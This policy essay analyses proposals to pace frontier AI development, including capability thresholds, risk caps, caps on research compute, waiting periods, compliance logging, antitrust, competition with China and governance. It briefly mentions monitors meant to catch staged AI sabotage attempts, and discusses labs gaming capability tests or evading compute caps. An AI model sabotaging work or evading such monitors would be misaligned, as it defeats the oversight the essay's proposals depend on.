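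Such a limit would slow labs only if they reached it before meeting its safety conditions. The best model in November scored 174 on Epoch's index, and the top score has been rising by about 14 points a year. If, hypothetically, labs agreed to stop at 180 until their monitors caught 99 percent of staged sabotage attempts, they would reach the limit in about five months. If the monitors took a year to meet that standard, the limit would delay everybody by about seven months. Downes (2026), in a commentary on OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That complaint is fair until somebody sets numerical thresholds and gives an outsider the power to block further development.

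The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, would have the government cap the risk each company poses. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from the company's activities, and the company would have to keep it below a set level, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month. It could do this by slowing down, improving its safeguards or choosing a safer design. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient.

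A risk cap of 1 percent a month allows about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe in a year, or about 30 percent if three labs each used their full allowance. Assessors would need to tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent risk, which nobody can yet do for AI. Lifland and colleagues consider a risk cap the ideal regime, but they concede that it needs more preparation than the alternatives and is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

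They therefore suggest starting with simpler rules. A government could order a temporary pause by making labs spend all their computing power on serving customers. It could bar labs from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after the model finished training. Or it could require every lab to devote at least 70 percent of its computing power to serving customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving no more than 5 percent for improving capabilities.

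In Gan's model, labs respond to a 25 percent safety floor by racing harder, and they take the computing power for both safety and research from their customers. The 70 percent minimum would prevent this by legally protecting the customers' share as well.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would directly cap the share of computing power that a lab spends on capabilities research. In their example, a lab uses 66 percent of its computing power for this research and 19 percent to serve customers. Under a cap of about 20 percent, the share for serving customers rises to 51 percent, and the shares for safety research and for detecting misuse nearly triple. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself faster and faster) by a year. They don't expect this to be enough to prevent disaster, and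 would use the year to negotiate a more durable arrangement.

### Choosing what to measure

Every limit needs a measure, and each measure misses some way of improving a model.

| What the rule limits | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | A lab knows it before training starts | Better algorithms and data |
| Pretraining loss | It reflects better algorithms, and labs can forecast it | Reinforcement learning and later improvements |
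| Score on a capability index | It is closest to what people worry about | Abilities outside the tests |
| Research share | It covers every stage of development | Growth in total computing power, and ideas that need little of it |

Computation is the easiest quantity to count, and it already determines which models the current laws cover. But a cap on computation wouldn't limit improvements in algorithms, which let a lab get more capability from the same number of operations.

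Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. A lab capped at 10<sup>26</sup> operations could then build a model next year that would take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, and one that would take 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> the year after. To hold capability steady, the government would have to lower the cap by two thirds every year, and it would have to know how fast the algorithms were improving.

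Pretraining loss captures much of what a measure of computing power misses, because a better algorithm lowers the loss even if the lab uses no more computing power. Labs often express loss as perplexity, where a perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure of the next token as someone choosing among four equally likely ones. According to Kaplan, labs can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a lab could often tell before an expensive run whether the model would cross a limit.

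Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each lab adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. Kaplan answered by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning largely explains why o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at about the same loss.

Labs would also have to measure loss on the same text. If the text were public, a lab could train on it and appear to cross the limit early, or leave similar material out of training and appear to stay within it. A regulator would do better to keep a varied sample of text secret and test every lab's models on it.

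A capability index is a more direct measure of the danger, but a lab learns a model's score only after building the model. The lab can also delay the training that brings out an ability until after the test. Lifland and colleagues recommend an index like Epoch's with some private tests, which would be harder to game. Measurement is becoming difficult even when labs don't game the tests. Kinniment and colleagues at METR warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure" as they improve.

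### How a limit redirects the race

The argument that limiting competition in one area shifts it to others is doubtful for safety floors, because few customers choose a lab for its work on catastrophic risk. The argument is much stronger for a limit on one part of capability development, because labs already compete hard on capability and can pursue it in several ways.

Suppose Birch has 100 units of computing power and splits them equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Each kind of training improves its models by the square root of the units used, so Birch gains about 14.1 points in total. A new law limits pretraining to 10 units. Birch moves the other 40 into reinforcement learning and still gains about 12.6 points. The law has cut pretraining by 80 percent but progress by only 11 percent. If it had limited both kinds of training to 10 units, progress would have fallen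 by 55 percent.

The figures depend on how easily one kind of training can replace the other. If reinforcement learning works well only on a strong pretrained model, Birch will lose more. But labs would look for the best substitute, as airlines that agreed to fly less on some routes could move their spare planes to others.

A cap on the research share avoids this problem because it covers both kinds of training. However, the computing power it allows for research grows with a lab's total. If Birch cuts its research share from 66 to 15 percent, its research slows sharply at first. But if its total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, Birch will be using as much for research after about 19 months as it did before the cut. Westover suggests limiting research to a fixed amount instead, such as 10 percent of the computing power that labs were using at the end of 2026.

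A research cap also leaves labs free to compete through ideas that need little computing power. Researchers could spend more time on theory or plan each experiment more carefully. The cap would therefore slow the race less than its size suggests, though experiments would probably remain a bottleneck.

Under a fixed limit on research computing, some of the redirected rivalry would be welcome. Labs could use the chips they can't use for research to serve customers, so they might cut prices and offer faster service. A waiting period doesn't move any computing power out of research. The fixed limit is also harder to escape by switching methods, and for both reasons it looks like the best single measure. A regulator could also track an index and tighten the limit if capabilities still rose too quickly, much as Lifland and colleagues propose for their minimum shares.

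### What restraint by one lab has bought

Anthropic has tried some of these ideas alone. It has postponed its next pretraining run until at least January 2027. It has also promised not to use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that over 100 more were following. Amodei presents these steps as experiments that Anthropic may change.

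The AI Futures Project has estimated how much such restrictions delay advanced AI. Its figures come from models with a wide range of possible outcomes, and the one for the research cap is a rough estimate.

| Restriction | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up for each new model | About 2 weeks to AI that fully automates AI research, and about 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
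| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |
| 15 percent cap on research share | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

A 14-day wait slows development more than the pretraining delay does if Anthropic maintains it, because it applies to every new model and interrupts the use of each model to improve the next. Lifland's estimate for the 60–90-day version is generous because it assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

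If six weeks without pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by so little, Anthropic probably also gives up little of its lead in reaching them. It could lose more commercially, because it will have an older model to sell in the meantime. Amodei points out that six weeks is a lot when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that only six more generations of Claude separate us from losing control. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days, and only if nobody made progress during them. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

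That moral argument doesn't depend on how much time stopping would gain. But as a way of slowing the industry, stopping alone has the same weakness as other caution by a single lab. In Gan's model, a single careful lab gets less than a third of the benefit of a common rule. A lab's restraint is more useful if it tests a method that a law could later impose on everyone. For example, Anthropic can find out whether its engineers can keep a new model out of capability research for two weeks, and how often they disagree about what counts as capability research.

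### Checking that labs comply

Labs will respect a shared limit only if they believe their rivals do too. Larsen and Dean propose that each lab log every job on its chips, including who ran it and how much computing time it took. AI classifiers and staff would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The lab would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

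Deciding which work falls under a cap on capability research is harder than counting that work. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could improve both safety and sales. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability research than exempt real capability research. They accept a fuzzy boundary as long as a lab can't get around the cap by relabelling its projects. This broad definition makes the cap harder to evade, but some useful safety work would then compete with capability research for the same small allowance.

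Dean and Larsen (2026) admit on the website for their proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, that a lab determined to cheat could get around basic logging. The lab could use outside computing power that its own logs don't record, or misclassify research. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the lab's computing power, a lab under a 15 percent cap could use 21 percent, or two fifths more than the law allows.

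Evaluators embedded in AI companies could look for such evasion. Amodei wants them to have broad access to training processes as well as finished models, and to report incidents and broken commitments. He cites the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* commits the company to hosting evaluators from several organisations. They would monitor how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how Anthropic divides its computing power.

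Karpf doubts that placing evaluators inside AI companies will work without government force. Bank supervisors can do their job because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would sit beside people with similar skills and much higher pay, and might hope to join them. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the energy company's fraud.

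Amodei's November outline partly answers this objection by making access compulsory. Who paid the evaluators and where they could work next would still matter. A levy on all frontier labs, paid to a public body that hires the evaluators, would keep any one lab from threatening their income. Barring evaluators from joining a lab they had inspected for a year or two afterward would reduce the temptation to please it, but would also make it harder to recruit good people.

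Confidentiality limits what evaluators can prove to others. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic and disclose that the company had redacted evidence, but rivals have to trust METR about the evidence it couldn't show. For a pace limit, it may be enough to publish a few standard figures, such as the research share, and show the supporting logs only to a regulator.

### Agreements between competitors

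A voluntary limit also has to comply with antitrust law, which in the United States bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Within about ten days of Amodei's September essay, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google. They accused the companies of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

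AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

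Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. A lab can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

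Another expert raised a Supreme Court case that is directly relevant to the race to the bottom. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. In 1978 the Court rejected this defence because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Courts might also reject it from labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous.

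Labs would have a stronger antitrust defense if each adopted a limit separately, as Pachocki suggests, although plaintiffs could still argue that matching promises amount to an agreement. A statute would avoid most of this difficulty, because labs that obey a limit set by Congress aren't agreeing with each other, and the government rather than the industry has decided how much competition to give up. Antitrust concerns are therefore a reason to set a pace limit by statute, but they aren't a decisive objection to having one.

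### Developers in other countries

An American limit doesn't bind labs in China. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and he would support a slowdown only if authoritarian states were prevented from building powerful AI first. He would combine limits on pace with tighter chip export controls.

How much a limit reduces the American lead depends on whether Chinese labs slow down too. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead, and a research cap delays them by a year. If Chinese labs continue at the same speed, they end up three months ahead. If every month of American delay also delays Chinese labs by half a month, American labs keep a three-month lead, and they would lose it entirely only if their delay reached 18 months.

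Lifland and colleagues expect that a slowdown at American labs would also slow Chinese companies somewhat. Chinese companies train on the output of American models and could steal American algorithms, so they would have less to copy. Westover thinks the American lead is larger than it looks, because Chinese developers partly rely on methods that American labs have already worked out. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, and it would probably weaken as Chinese labs caught up and had to rely more on their own research.

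Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how long a slowdown needs to last. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement would be necessary. On that view, the United States should pause AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume as slowly as it safely can if China refuses a deal.

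There is therefore a reasonable case for a short American limit even without China, provided that the government monitors the American lead and can relax the limit if the lead shrinks too far. The case for a limit lasting several years is reasonable only if China joins or other measures slow Chinese labs. The two governments have taken a small step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline wouldn't verify anyone's research share.

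### Lost benefits

Delaying AI development does harm even if nobody cheats. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay means that many people die of illnesses that AI would otherwise have cured in time.

Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits each year for 50 years, and a catastrophe would end them all. Delaying it by one year would give up 2 percent of the total, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points or more. This calculation leaves out the people a catastrophe would kill, and including them would strengthen the case for delay. It also counts a benefit to one generation as making up for a loss to another, although later benefits may come too late for someone who is ill now.

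Some opponents of a pause fear that it could become permanent. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that investment drives AI progress in the short run and depends on momentum, so a pause would scare investors away and restarting might be very hard. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

This objection applies more to a full pause than to a research cap, which lets labs keep using their chips and earn more from customers. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) similarly considers stopping and restarting AI progress a blunder but sees pacing as a choice of speed that a government can adjust. Investors also reacted calmly to Anthropic's announcement, and Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence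 of how investors would respond to a year-long cap on every lab, since many of them invested in the hope of a breakthrough.

### Who gains and who decides

Whether a pace limit protects the largest labs depends on its design. If one lab has ten times as many chips as its rival, capping the share of computing power that each can spend on research still leaves it with ten times as much for research, so the ranking hardly changes. A capability threshold stops the larger lab first and lets its rival catch up. If labs can pass the threshold by proving their models safe, the rule favours the lab with the most safety researchers, which is likely to be a rich one. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, so newcomers would be exempt until they become serious competitors.

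Karpf's larger complaint is that the companies are designing the rules. He argues that Amodei expects the AI industry to regulate itself, and notes that the FTC could already hold companies liable for harm more aggressively. The charge of self-regulation is too strong, because even the September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with a federal law. But Karpf is right that a lab has a stake in which measure the law adopts. A limit on computation favors labs with efficient algorithms, while a limit on loss favors labs that excel at reinforcement learning.

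The main alternative is for public officials to decide, but they can also favour some companies or give in to pressure. Amodei would let the government block a model only through a defined administrative process. Lifland replies that contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so young, but would still rather give this power to the government than to the labs. Another advantage of a numerical cap on research computing is that it leaves officials less discretion than a judgement about risk does. Congress could set the initial cap and require a public vote to change it.

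Parekh (2026) writes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that legislation may become more likely after January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Leicht warns that if nobody works out the details of enforcement beforehand, policymakers will turn to a flawed version when an accident or a sudden advance alarms them. Lawmakers who haven't decided whether to slow AI down could begin by requiring audited reports of how each lab uses its computing power. Larsen and Dean point out that nearly every kind of pace limit would benefit from such reports, and labs could start producing them before anyone agrees on the right speed.
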